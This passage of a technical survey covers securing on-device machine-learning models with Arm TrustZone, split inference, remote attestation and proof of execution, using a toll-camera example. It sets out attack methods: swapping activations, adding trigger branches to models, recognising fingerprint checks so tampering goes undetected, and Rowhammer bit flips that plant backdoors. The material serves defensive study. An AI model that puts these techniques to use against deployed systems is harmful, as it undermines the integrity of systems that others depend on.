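*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) describes Arm TrustZone as the most widely used TEE in edge devices. On application processors, the chips that run Linux or Android in phones and Jetson modules, TrustZone gives each processor core two modes that it switches between. The Normal World runs the ordinary operating system and its programs, while the Secure World runs a second, much smaller operating system and a few trusted applications, which handle keys and other sensitive work.

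Every memory request includes an extra bit that shows which world it comes from. The hardware blocks any Normal World request for a secure address, even one from the kernel. Requests to peripherals also include this bit, so a chip can reserve a sensor for the Secure World.

On a Jetson, the Secure World runs a version of OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone. Developers find OP-TEE awkward because a trusted application cannot start extra threads, has no standard C library, and must use a special programming interface (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*). Existing vision software needs a good deal of rewriting to run there.

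If the toll camera's classifier is a trusted application, labelling one vehicle takes five steps:

1. An ordinary program puts the frame into shared memory, a buffer that both worlds can read and write, and asks OP-TEE's driver in the Linux kernel to call the classifier.
2. The driver executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call. This starts the secure monitor, a small piece of code that saves the state of the Normal World and switches the processor to the Secure World.
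3. OP-TEE passes the request to the classifier. If the classifier is not yet running, OP-TEE first loads it and checks its signature with a public key built into OP-TEE itself.
4. The classifier copies the frame into secure memory, runs the network and writes the label into the shared buffer.
5. The monitor switches back, and the ordinary program reads the label.

Copying the frame in step 4 prevents a Normal World program from changing it while the network reads it. But the frame comes from the Normal World and the label goes back there, so an intruder in the Normal World kernel can replace the frame before the call, change the label afterwards, or never make the call.

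### The same division on a microcontroller

A microcontroller combines a small processor, working memory and permanent storage on one chip. It has no memory management unit, the hardware with which larger processors give each program its own view of memory. TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for these chips, divides up the memory addresses instead. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes two attribution units that label each range of addresses as Secure, Non-Secure or Non-Secure Callable. Code in the Secure World sets the labels at start-up and can change those in one of the units while the device runs.

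Suppose a battery-powered sensor beside the road classifies vehicles by the vibrations they cause. Its ordinary program calls a function through an entry point in the Non-Secure Callable range and passes it the address of the recorded signal. The function runs in Secure memory. It should first check that the address is in Non-Secure memory, because a malicious caller could otherwise make it read or overwrite a secret. It then classifies the signal and returns the result. The Normal World can enter Secure code only through these entry points, so an intruder cannot jump into the middle of a function and skip the check.

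### Why the model does not fit

ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights, which take up 25.6 MB at one byte each or 102 MB at four bytes each. *te-comp* (2026), which describes a compiler for neural networks on microcontrollers, gives typical memory sizes for these chips. The table compares those sizes with the secure memory that Mo et al. and Kiri et al. report.

| Memory | Size |
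|---|---|
| Weights of ResNet-50 at one byte each | 25.6 MB |
| Secure memory for a trusted application on the HiKey 960, a development board comparable to a phone | 14 MiB (14.7 MB) |
| Permanent storage (flash) of a typical microcontroller | 0.5 to 4 MB |
| Working memory (RAM) of a typical microcontroller | 128 to 512 KB |
| Secure RAM of a low-end microcontroller | Tens of KB |

ResNet-50 would be about 400 times too large for 64 KB of secure RAM. It is an unlikely choice for such a chip, but even small models can need too much RAM. The weights can stay in flash, part of which the Secure World can reserve for itself, but each layer's results need RAM. With *te-comp*, a language model of 8.3 million weights runs on a microcontroller at about one token (a word or piece of a word) per second. The model needs 3.62 MB of flash and 249 KB of RAM, which is several times the secure RAM that Kiri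 and colleagues consider.

Application processors have far more memory, but the device usually reserves the secure portion at start-up, and the Normal World cannot use it even when the Secure World is idle. Reserving 100 MB for an occasional classification would therefore leave 100 MB less for everything else on the device.

### The whole model inside

Vandenberghe and colleagues ran a complete image classifier, MobileNetV2, in the Secure World of a Jetson AGX Orin. To avoid rewriting it for OP-TEE, they used WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that compilers for more than seventy languages can produce. One compiler turns the model into C code, and another turns that into WebAssembly. The model's distributor encrypts and signs the WebAssembly program. On the device, a trusted application derives the decryption key from a secret in the fuses that only the Secure World can read, checks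 the signature, decrypts the program and runs it in a small WebAssembly runtime.

Inference with the WebAssembly program took 5.6% longer in OP-TEE than under ordinary Linux (the paper's abstract rounds this to 6%). It took twice as long as native code under Linux, and nearly all of that increase came from WebAssembly. The paper gives the times in microseconds, which is implausibly fast for this network on a CPU, but the ratios do not depend on the unit. On a set of numerical benchmarks, native code ran 2.6% slower in OP-TEE than under Linux. TrustZone itself therefore adds little running time to a program that would have used only the CPU anyway.

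Memory was a bigger problem. A native version of the classifier, at 14.9 MiB, was too large for OP-TEE to load. The WebAssembly runtime avoids this limit by taking memory from OP-TEE's general pool instead of the space reserved for the trusted application, but this leaves less memory for other trusted applications.

The team designed the system to prevent theft of the model, but it also protects the model's integrity. If an intruder alters the encrypted file, the trusted application rejects it, and while the model is running, its weights are in secure memory. The design still needs rollback protection for the model, and an intruder could disable the classifier by deleting the file.

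*TEE-X* (2026), a design for larger vision models, also runs the network on the CPU in OP-TEE but keeps the weights outside secure memory. An ordinary program loads them into Normal World memory and shares them with the trusted application, because shared memory does not count towards the TrustZone limit. Intermediate results stay in secure memory. An intruder can write to shared memory, so this arrangement resists tampering only if the trusted application copies each block of weights into secure memory and then checks the copy. If it checked the weights before copying them, an intruder could change them in between.

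According to *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), putting a whole model into a TEE can slow it down by up to 50 times. The twofold slowdown on the Jetson is much smaller, probably in part because both versions ran on the CPU. A device that normally runs its model on a graphics processor (GPU) also loses the GPU's speed if the TEE cannot use it safely. *TEE-X* stays on the CPU because using the GPU could expose the weights and intermediate data.

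### Splitting the model between the worlds

Mo and colleagues proposed running only some layers in the Secure World. A network computes one layer after another, and layer *l* takes the previous layer's outputs, or activations, and computes

a(l) = f(w(l) · a(l−1) + b(l)),

where w(l) and b(l) are the layer's weights and biases and f is a simple nonlinear function. In their system, DarkneTZ, an ordinary program runs the first layers and passes the activations through shared memory to a trusted application. This runs the remaining layers and returns the prediction.

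The researchers wanted to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A model's last layers reveal the most about membership. With only the output layer in the Secure World of a HiKey 960, the attack did no better than guessing, and inference took about 3% more processor time. With as many layers as the secure memory could hold, a single inference took up to ten times as long. The researchers attribute this mainly to setup, such as loading the trusted application and allocating memory, which later inferences do not repeat. The 10% overhead in the paper's abstract applies to training.

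DarkneTZ does not keep the outer layers secret, and hiding a few layers may not protect a model from theft. Developers often start from a public model and adjust it with private data. Oesch and colleagues explain that an attacker can use the public model to undermine a split that its designers thought was safe. In TEESlice, the design from *No Privacy Left Outside*, developers separate the private components from the public ones before training, so that the private ones can go into the TEE. The goal is to limit a thief to querying the device and reading the labels. Making even an inaccurate copy that way usually takes tens of thousands of queries, whereas a thief who can read the weights needs hardly any. The paper also found that the amount a developer must hide varies with the model and the data, so no fixed number of layers is safe for every model.

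*SPOILER* (Kang, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off: models split after training leak information, while models split before training run slowly. Some designs reduce the overhead. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) hides only the most critical arrays of numbers in the model, and reports nearly as much protection as hiding the whole model, at an average of 5.85 times the speed of earlier work. *AegisGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) cuts latency by a factor of two to three and secure memory by a factor of four compared with earlier splits. Copies that thieves trained by attacking the system reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the whole model was in the TEE. These results measure resistance to theft, not whether an intruder could change the model's answers.

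TSQP splits the arithmetic within each layer. It works on quantised models, which store weights as small integers and use scale factors to bring results back into the right range. Huang and colleagues say it keeps the scale factors in the TEE and leaves the 8-bit arithmetic outside.

### Language models and untrusted accelerators

Language models need more memory than most image classifiers, and many are too slow without an accelerator. *TZ-LLM* (2025) lets the secure memory region grow and shrink. The Secure World and Normal World also take turns using the NPU, a processor specialised for neural networks, to speed up the model. The Secure World handles the protected data, while general control of the NPU stays in the Normal World. On a Rockchip processor, the delay before the first token was up to 90.9% shorter than in a simple TEE version, and the model produced later tokens up to 23.2%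 faster. These figures don't measure how much slower the system is than an unprotected model.

Other designs send the heavy arithmetic to an untrusted GPU in disguised form. One method is to shuffle the weights. Let *x* be a row of activations, *W* a matrix of weights, and *P* a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of whatever it multiplies. The developer gives the GPU the shuffled weights PᵀW. If the activations arrive in the matching order, as xP, the GPU computes

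(xP)(PᵀW) = x(PPᵀ)W = xW,

because PPᵀ is the identity matrix. The GPU produces the right result, but anyone who copies the shuffled weights needs *P* to use them, and *P* stays in the TEE.

Several of these disguises have failed. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) recovered private weights by comparing the directions of the disguised weights with those of a public model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) defeated ArrowCloak, another scheme for disguising language-model weights, by exploiting mathematical regularities in the weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) attacked TransLinkGuard, which shuffles weights as above and adds random noise to some activations. To save time, the TEE makes this noise from a small stock of vectors prepared in advance. Because it keeps reusing them, an observer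 can eventually separate the noise from the data. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, in about six minutes.

### Changing what stays outside

An intruder can make one haulier's lorries pass as cars without knowing any secret weights. Suppose the toll camera uses a split like DarkneTZ's, with the earlier layers running outside the trusted application. The intruder records the activations that these layers produce for an ordinary car. Whenever one of the haulier's lorries passes, a malicious program gives the trusted application this recording in place of the real activations. The protected layers compute correctly and return "car". The trusted application cannot detect the substitution because it has no access to the frame or the computation in the earlier layers.

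The intruder could also modify the outer layers themselves. Huang and colleagues describe DeepPayload, an attack in which the attacker takes a phone model apart, adds a branch that looks for a trigger, and puts the model back together. They also describe TYPHON, in which the attacker rewrites selected weights without retraining. Huang and colleagues do not present either as an attack on a split model, so the attacks' success rates may not carry over. But a branch added to the outer layers could make the substitution described above whenever it detects a trigger.

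Mo and colleagues tested DarkneTZ only against membership inference, and they rely on the TEE to protect only what is inside it. Any system that splits a model between a TEE and the rest of the device has the same weakness if the TEE accepts outside results without checking them. Disguising the weights makes a precise edit harder, but the intruder can still replace the GPU's results.

Some designs do check the work done outside the TEE. Saini and colleagues describe the method used in Soter, an earlier system that splits work between a TEE and a GPU, and report that TSQP uses it too. The TEE mixes test inputs, called fingerprints, with the real data. It has the correct result for each fingerprint, and the GPU is not supposed to be able to tell fingerprints from real data.

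Working out each correct result from scratch would take as long as the work that the TEE wants to avoid, so the method uses the fact that multiplying by weights is a linear operation. Call this operation *F*. In advance, the TEE chooses ten secret inputs m₁ to m₁₀ and stores F(m₁) to F(m₁₀). For each check, it draws ten random numbers r₁ to r₁₀ and makes the fingerprint

m = r₁m₁ + r₂m₂ + … + r₁₀m₁₀.

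Because *F* is linear, the correct result is

F(m) = r₁F(m₁) + r₂F(m₂) + … + r₁₀F(m₁₀).

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, computing F(m) directly takes a million multiplications, while making the fingerprint and its expected result from the stored values takes 20,000. If an intruder changes the weights and the GPU applies the changed weights to the whole batch, the result for the fingerprint will almost certainly be wrong, and the TEE stops.

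To avoid being caught, the intruder has to recognise the fingerprints and process them with the original weights. Saini and colleagues found a way to do this. Every fingerprint is a combination of the same ten vectors, so all of them lie in the same ten-dimensional space, while real activations vary in many other directions. By comparing the data from many inferences, the intruder can find the directions that keep recurring, use them to identify each fingerprint, and tamper with everything else. Saini and colleagues describe this as a complete bypass of the integrity checks. They used Soter as their case study and applied the conclusion to TSQP because it has the same mechanism.

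Using a fresh secret input for each check would remove the recurring directions, but the TEE would have to do the full multiplication each time. Saini and colleagues consider the stored vectors necessary for hiding the weights of large language models, but only a tempting shortcut for integrity checks. A slower and safer check may therefore be practical for a camera that classifies a few vehicles a minute. Verification also does not require keeping the weights secret. Slalom, which Oesch and colleagues cite, can verify the linear layers that an untrusted accelerator computes, even though the accelerator sees the weights.

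| Design | Inside the TEE | Outside | How a kernel intruder could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly design of Vandenberghe and colleagues | Whole model | Incoming frames, returned labels | Replace a frame or a label |
| DarkneTZ | Last layers | Earlier layers | As above, or alter the earlier layers or their results |
| TEESlice | Private components | Public components | As above, or alter the public components or their results |
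| TSQP | Scale factors, fingerprint checks | 8-bit arithmetic | As above, or alter the arithmetic after learning to recognise the fingerprints |

### Sensors and accelerators outside the boundary

Even with the whole model in the TEE, an intruder can replace the camera's frames or labels. The labels are relatively easy to protect. The trusted application can use a key that stays in the Secure World to compute a message authentication code over each label, the time and a running number, and attach the code to the label. The toll office could then detect altered, repeated or missing labels.

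Protecting the frames is harder. Mo and colleagues point out that TrustZone can reserve a camera for the Secure World if the chip connects it through a suitable bus. But the Secure World then needs a driver for the image sensor, and perhaps the code that crops and scales each frame. Without these, an intruder could replace the frames before they reached the trusted application, even if the application itself classified them correctly.

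Some peripherals can also bypass the processor. A direct memory access (DMA) controller moves data between memory and devices by itself, so an intruder who programs one might use it to reach secure memory. Kiri and colleagues assume the controller has separate permissions for each region of memory, as it does on their development board's chip. Control over this access differs between platforms, and Oesch and colleagues list it among the main things that determine how much protection a TEE gives in practice.

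### Flaws in trusted applications

An isolated program can still contain bugs. If a trusted application mishandles a malformed input from the Normal World, an attacker may be able to run code inside the Secure World. The risk grows with the size of the trusted computing base, which is all the code and hardware that must be correct for the protection to hold. Splitting the model does not necessarily keep this base small. Kiri and colleagues note that even a partial model usually needs a full inference engine beside it in the Secure World. On a microcontroller, the same Secure World often contains the device's keys and update code. A bug in the engine could then expose them, leaving the device less secure than if the model had stayed outside.

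One remedy is to put less code inside the Secure World. The compiler that Vandenberghe and colleagues used turns a model into plain C with fixed buffers, so the Secure World needs no general inference engine. However, the compiler supports only about half of the operations in ONNX, the common model format it reads. VECODI, by Kiri and colleagues, runs even the inference code outside the Secure World, under special protection, and cuts the trusted computing base by about 96% compared with earlier TEE designs.

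Another approach is to limit the damage that flaws in the model's code can do. Vandenberghe and colleagues run the model as a WebAssembly program, in a sandbox that restricts the memory and functions it can reach. They therefore don't have to assume that the model's code is free of flaws, but they must trust the runtime. The runtime adds code to the trusted computing base, so the benefit depends on it having fewer serious bugs than the model code it contains.

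The interface between the worlds is also vulnerable. A trusted application receives commands and memory addresses from the Normal World, but cannot easily check which program they belong to or what that program may access. A malicious program could pass it another program's address and have it read or change data there. *MATEE* (2026) counters this with pointer authentication, an Arm processor feature that attaches a short cryptographic code to a memory address. The extra checks increased DarkneTZ's running time by 1.27% on average and 4.44% at most. They would not help if the trusted application mishandled a command from a program entitled to send it, and they would not have prevented the March 2026 flaw that left the Jetson's disk-key service running.

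### Faults caused by software

TrustZone keeps the Normal World out of secure memory, but the two worlds share the same processor. Operating systems adjust a processor's speed and voltage to save power. Two older attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, used these controls to make the processor miscalculate while it ran protected code. Oesch and colleagues report that CLKSCREW broke TrustZone and Plundervolt broke SGX, a TEE on Intel processors. Unlike the glitching attack on the Tegra X2, neither requires physical access to the device, so an intruder who controls the kernel could attempt either one over a network.

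Both attacks worked on particular processors, and current ones may not have the same weakness. Intel responded to Plundervolt in December 2019 with updates that can lock the voltage control. On Arm chips, the hardware or the Secure World can refuse unsafe combinations of clock speed and voltage. These measures only stop software from causing faults, so a thief who has the camera can still cause them by disturbing the power supply from outside.

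Many of the designs above offer no guarantee against that thief. Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude fault injection and other invasive physical attacks, including two from 2026 in which attackers placed their own hardware between a processor and its memory. Kiri and colleagues also exclude fault injection, along with side channels such as power consumption, and Saini and colleagues assume that the TEE resists all physical attacks. The results therefore apply mainly to an intruder who controls the software. Oesch and colleagues want anyone who claims that a TEE resists an attacker with a captured device to list the physical attacks they tried on it, those they added protection against and those they left out of consideration.

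## Remote attestation and proof of execution

Secure boot and a TEE run inside the camera, where the toll office cannot see them. A thief could replace the whole camera with a similar one that has secure boot switched off and a model that labels every lorry as a car, and the office would still receive labels. Remote attestation gives the office evidence of which software the camera has loaded. The camera records hashes of that software, signs them with a key that its ordinary software cannot reach, and sends them to someone who knows what the hashes should be. Proof of execution also ties a particular answer to a particular run of the model.

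### Measured boot

In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it, and the resulting hash is called a measurement. The camera stores its measurements in a register inside a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, because a malicious kernel would overwrite its own measurement in ordinary memory. Software can only extend this register, not set it to a value of its choice. To extend it, the TPM appends the new measurement to the old value and hashes the result. The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) wrote a script that reproduces this operation.

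new value = H(old value followed by measurement)

Suppose the camera starts a bootloader, a kernel and the program that runs the model, in that order. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so the table replaces H with a toy rule that multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0.

| Software, with its three measurements | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
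|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (214, 650, 377) | 214 | 284 | 181 |
| Altered kernel (214, 651, 377) | 214 | 285 | 212 |
| Kernel and model program swapped (214, 377, 650) | 214 | 011 | 991 |

Each final value depends on every measurement and on their order. With the toy rule, an attacker who altered the kernel could still get back to 181 by giving the last program a measurement of 346. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a value, and the attacker would also need a working program that hashes to it. The altered kernel cannot remove the evidence either, because the bootloader measured it before it ran and only a restart resets the register.

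The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the device also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log needs no protection of its own, because anyone can recompute the register's value from it and reject a log that does not match.

U-Boot, a bootloader for embedded devices, measures the kernel, the initrd and the boot arguments by default, according to U-Boot's *measured boot*. The March 2026 attack on Jetson modules inserted extra boot arguments, which a bootloader that measured the final arguments in this way would probably have recorded. U-Boot does not measure the model by default, but the initrd's measurement covers the model indirectly if the maker has put the root hash of the model's partition into the initrd.

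A device without a TPM chip can run a TPM in software. Trusted Firmware-A's *Interaction between Measured Boot and an fTPM (PoC)* describes a prototype in which Arm's start-up code writes the log, and a TPM running as a trusted application in OP-TEE then uses the log to extend its registers. This TPM is not yet running when the first stages load, so it has to rely on the log they pass it.

A camera with an altered kernel still starts normally under measured boot, so the change matters only if somebody reads the measurements.

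### From challenge to decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. It is RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It defines roles and the information that passes between them, and leaves message formats to others.

| Role | Task | In the toll example |
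|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed claims about itself, called evidence | The camera |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | A server at the toll office |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The billing system |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The team that builds the camera's software |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its signing key | The chip maker |

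An exchange between them could run as follows:

1. The verifier sends the camera a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. An isolated part of the camera, the attesting environment, collects the register values and the log. It adds the nonce and signs everything with the camera's attestation key.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. A certificate from the chip maker shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
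4. The verifier recomputes the register from the log and compares the measurements with the reference values. Its policy may require an exact match, or accept any release on an approved list.
5. The verifier signs a result. The billing system applies a policy of its own, for example by setting aside the labels of a camera that failed.

Without the nonce, an intruder could record good evidence before breaking in and replay it afterwards. A signed timestamp would also prevent this, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. They describe a third option, in which a central server periodically sends the same number to all devices and verifiers, so the verifier does not have to store a separate nonce for every camera. But an attacker who can delay those numbers may get old evidence accepted as fresh.

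One practical advantage of attestation over secure boot is that the operator keeps the policy at the office and can change it quickly. A Jetson will still start the flawed initrd from before September 2026 because the initrd's signature remains valid. With attestation, the operator could remove that initrd's hash from the verifier's approved list, and any camera that loaded it would fail the next check.

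The chip maker's certificate shows only that the chip is genuine. A thief could buy the same module, install an exact copy of the operator's software and pass every comparison. Birkholz and colleagues make this point about company laptops, arguing that a network should admit only those the company owns, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The toll office likewise needs a list of its own cameras' keys.

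The attestation key must stay secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign false evidence as that camera. If the maker generates keys outside the chips and copies them in at the factory, anyone with access along the way may keep a copy. A key generated inside the chip never has to leave it, but the maker must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from that chip. The verifier must also trust the boot ROM, because no earlier stage exists to measure it.

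### Releasing the model's key

Oesch and colleagues consider a TEE on an edge device most useful for gatekeeping, which means the device must prove its state before it receives the model or the key to decrypt it. RFC 9334 lists this among its example uses of remote attestation.

The toll camera would store its model encrypted, without the key. At start-up, a trusted application generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in the signed evidence. If the office accepts the evidence, it encrypts the model's key with that public key and sends it. Only the trusted application can decrypt the reply, so an intruder in the Normal World who relays the messages learns nothing useful.

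In the WebAssembly design described earlier, the camera derives the decryption key from a secret in its own fuses, so it can always decrypt the model. With attestation, the operator can withhold the key, but the camera needs a network connection at every start. The camera could store the key to avoid this, but then it would have proved its state only once. The operator also cannot take back a key or model it has already released.

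Withholding the key prevents a tampered camera from using the model, but an intruder can still make the camera send "car" without running any model. The billing system therefore also needs to check attestation results.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe a timer in a protected environment that restarts the device unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results confirming that the device is healthy. This removes intruders who cannot survive a restart and stops malware from delaying an update by preventing a restart. The operator would have to plan for failures of its own server, which could otherwise make every camera restart repeatedly.

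### What can change after the check

Suppose the camera starts at midnight with approved software. At one o'clock an intruder breaks into the running kernel and edits the weights in memory. At two the office sends a fresh nonce, and the camera returns correctly signed evidence that matches every reference value. The nonce proves that the camera signed the evidence after two o'clock, but the register still holds the measurements from midnight. Engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. More frequent attestation does not close this gap if each report only repeats the measurements taken at start-up.

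One remedy is to measure the software again while it runs. In 2021, Abidi, Kumar and Sen did this on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a small single-board computer, in *Practical Attestation for Edge Devices Running Compute Heavy Machine Learning Applications*. One of their test applications estimated traffic at a junction from camera images. Code in the Secure World can hash the whole Linux kernel in memory, but this took about two seconds and paused the application. Hashing one piece at a time in a fixed order would interrupt it less, but malware could then move to a piece that had just been checked.

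PracAttest divides the kernel of about 8.5 MB into 2,130 segments of 4 KB and stores a hash of each in secure memory, using 66 KB in total. Each check covers one segment, chosen at random. The system then waits for a random time, which is shorter on average when the processor is idle and never exceeds a tenth of the time the application needs for one inference. For the traffic application, the limit is 50 milliseconds.

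If malware occupies *k* of *n* segments and keeps moving, the chance that *l* checks all miss it is

P = ((n − k) / n)^l.

If 0.5% of the segments (about ten) are infected, the malware has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of escaping detection in 1,608 checks. On the traffic application, that many checks took 12.2 seconds on average and raised the mean inference time only from 0.53 to 0.54 seconds. Detection is much weaker for malware small enough to fit into a single segment, which by the same formula has a 47% chance of escaping each round of 1,608 checks. Several rounds would probably catch it, but an intruder who needs only a few seconds could be gone by then.

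PracAttest checks the kernel's code and relies on a Linux feature to compare the application's files with stored hashes. Neither check would detect an edit to the copy of the weights in memory. Abidi and colleagues also exclude attacks that string together fragments of existing code, since these don't change the code.

### Who takes the measurement, and of what

Oesch and colleagues warn that a hash reported by an untrusted application proves little. A malicious application can store the approved model's hash and send it on request while running a different model. Mixing the nonce into the hash makes this harder, because the application then has to compute a new hash each time. But it can keep a copy of the approved model just to compute these hashes.

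A design for microcontrollers shows how easily this problem returns. Baciu, Braeken and colleagues (2024), in *Secure TinyML on Edge Devices*, built theirs on a development board with a 250 MHz Arm processor, TrustZone and 2 MB of flash. The device answers a challenge with two signed messages, called tokens:

| | Platform token | Model token |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Device identity, hashes of the bootloader, the secure software and the application | Model name and version, training data, accuracy, model hash |
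| Origin of the signing key | Chip maker | Device maker or another party |
| Size | 547 bytes | 537 bytes, or up to 9,468 with a description of every layer |

The model token contains a hash of the platform token, so nobody can combine it with a platform token from an uncompromised device. The team tested the design with models that detect unusual machine noises. Producing both tokens took 27.8 milliseconds in the fastest version, compared with the 15 to 20 milliseconds they report for one inference. Versions that described the network's layers took up to six times as long as an inference. Either delay is acceptable for a device that attests a few times a day.

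The fastest version, however, uses a model hash that the maker stored at installation, so the verifier would receive the same hash even if someone later changed the model. The slower version hashes the model when the challenge arrives. The model is stored in the Normal World and reaches the secure software in 12 kB pieces through a buffer that both worlds share. The design suggests that the Normal World application that handles attestation requests also fills this buffer. If so, an intruder who controls the application could supply the approved model while running another. The smallest model in the tests takes up only 58 kB, so there would be room for a spare copy.

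The secure software could avoid this by reading the model from the address that the inference code uses. Baciu and colleagues also have the device verify the model at start-up as part of the firmware, so the intruder would have to make the switch while the device is running. The accuracy and training data in the token are the maker's statements, which the device cannot test.

Attached hardware raises a similar problem. Oesch and colleagues note that a verifier learns nothing about an accelerator from measurements of the main processor it is connected to. RFC 9334 treats such a machine as a composite device. Each part has its own attesting environment and produces its own evidence, which a lead attester collects and passes on. The RFC's example is a large network router in which only one of many plug-in cards can reach the verifier. If the toll camera's accelerator cannot attest for itself,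 the office can learn at most which firmware the main processor sent to the accelerator.

### Proof of execution with VECODI

Even perfect measurements only describe the software on a device, but the billing system uses the labels. A label from an approved camera might come from the approved model or from a line of code that always prints "car". In proof of execution, the root of trust signs a statement that a particular program ran from beginning to end and produced a particular output. It does not sign if anything interrupted the run.

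VECODI, which Kiri and colleagues published in June 2026, does this on microcontrollers with TrustZone. It would suit the roadside sensor that classifies vehicles by their vibrations. VECODI adds a third environment, called Shangri-La, between the Secure World and the Normal World, to keep the inference code out of the Secure World while protecting it from intruders in the Normal World. Shangri-La's code and data are in Normal World memory, and the Secure World changes the security label on that memory as needed.

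1. **Installation.** The model's provider stores a program and the model in ordinary flash, with the private part of the model encrypted. The program contains both the sensor driver and the inference code. The Secure World keeps a hash of this package, the decryption key, the public keys of the provider and the authorised user, and a limit on the number of inferences.
2. **Creation.** The Secure World hashes the package and refuses to continue if the result differs from the stored hash. It then labels the package's memory Secure, which locks out the Normal World, and decrypts the private weights.
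3. **Request.** The user sends a signed request with a counter that must be higher than the last one used. The Secure World checks the signature, the counter and the limit.
4. **Execution.** The Secure World switches off interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop its current task for another. It labels the package Non-Secure and starts the program at its fixed entry point. The program reads the sensor and runs the model.
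5. **Proof.** When the program finishes, the Secure World erases its working memory, labels the package Secure again and signs the proof.

While the program runs, its memory carries the same label as the rest of the Normal World. This is safe because the chip has a single core and interrupts are off, so no other code can run in the meantime. The label also keeps the program out of the Secure World, so a bug in the inference code cannot expose the keys there.

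The signature covers the program, the counter, the model's identity, any settings sent with the request, the output and the provider's public key. This lets a verifier detect a different model, an edited label or an old result sent again. The counter serves as a nonce, so the verifier must get its current value from a source it trusts, such as the provider.

VECODI closes the gap between check and use for this one program, because the package stays locked from the check until it runs. It also protects the input against software attacks, since the approved program reads the sensor itself. The verifier never needs to see that input, which would be useful to a toll operator that deletes its pictures.

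### Costs and assumptions of VECODI

Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board with a 110 MHz processor, using a 76 KB image classifier. VECODI needs 1,523 lines of trusted code, 95.64% fewer than the 34,865 in a version with the inference code in the Secure World. The trusted code stays the same whatever model the device runs.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Inference without VECODI's protection | 1,160.93 ms |
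| Inference with VECODI | 1,161.76 ms |
| Signing the proof | 230.38 ms |
| Creating the environment | 76.57 ms |
| Changing the authorised user or the limit | 457.03 ms |

VECODI adds 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to an inference. The comparison program ran in the Normal World because the board's 64 KB of secure memory could not hold the whole model. The 0.07% excludes the time taken to sign the result, on the grounds that any device that authenticates its results has to sign them. For a sensor that signs nothing today, the increase would be at least 231 milliseconds, or about 20%. The time taken to create the environment matters less, because most devices would create it once per session.

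To reduce the overhead of signing, the program could take several sensor readings in one run and cover them all with one proof. The device could also replace the signature with a message authentication code. Since anyone who can check such a code can also forge one, Kiri and colleagues suggest that the provider should then be the only verifier.

The team also ran one test for each type of attack. They tried to read the private weights, write to the protected code, replay a request, exceed the limit and substitute another package's identity, and the board blocked every attempt. These tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they were not a search for bugs in the 1,523 lines. VECODI's guarantees rest on several assumptions:

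- The Secure World contains no exploitable flaws, and secure boot has started it correctly.
- The chip can restrict direct memory access, so that a peripheral cannot change the package while the program runs.
- The provider has written the program correctly. If a crafted signal can take control of the inference code, the Secure World stays safe, but it may sign a proof for a false result.
- Nobody attacks or modifies the hardware. Someone who disconnects the vibration sensor and wires in a signal generator would get valid proofs for invented traffic.

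Kiri and colleagues also exclude denial of service. An intruder can stop the sensor from producing proofs, but the toll office would notice that they were missing.

Switching off interrupts leaves the device unable to respond to anything else for more than a second per inference. This is acceptable for a vibration sensor, but may not be for a device that also controls a motor. Kiri and colleagues propose an extension that allows interrupts. It would make the program and the table of interrupt handlers read-only during the run and include a hash of that table in the proof.

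VECODI would not work unchanged on the Jetson in the toll camera, because that chip has several cores and another core could alter the memory while the program ran. The split designs for larger chips do not replace it either. Kiri and colleagues compared VECODI with four earlier TrustZone systems, including DarkneTZ, and found that none of the four lets a verifier detect a forged result. On a Jetson, the nearest equivalent is the arrangement described earlier, in which a trusted application runs the whole model and authenticates each label, and the Secure World also controls the image sensor.

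## Checking weights and arithmetic during inference

Secure boot, verified storage and start-up measurements can't detect changes made to the toll camera's weights in working memory, where the accelerator reads them again for every vehicle. To detect such changes, the camera has to check the weights as it uses them or the results of the arithmetic. Both checks run inside the device, unlike test queries, which are sent through the model's ordinary interface.

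### What a few flipped bits can do

DRAM, the common type of working memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. When a program reads one row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to. The attacker needs to run a program on the camera but does not need to control the kernel.

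Edge models often store each weight as an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 5 changes it to 4, but flipping the highest bit changes it to −123. A few errors of that size can outweigh the effect of the other weights in a layer.

Researchers first searched for the most damaging bits to flip in 2019. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 flips chosen by this search reduced the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, from about 70% to below 0.2%. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1%. *TBT*, also from 2019, showed that several flips could insert a backdoor into a model already in use.

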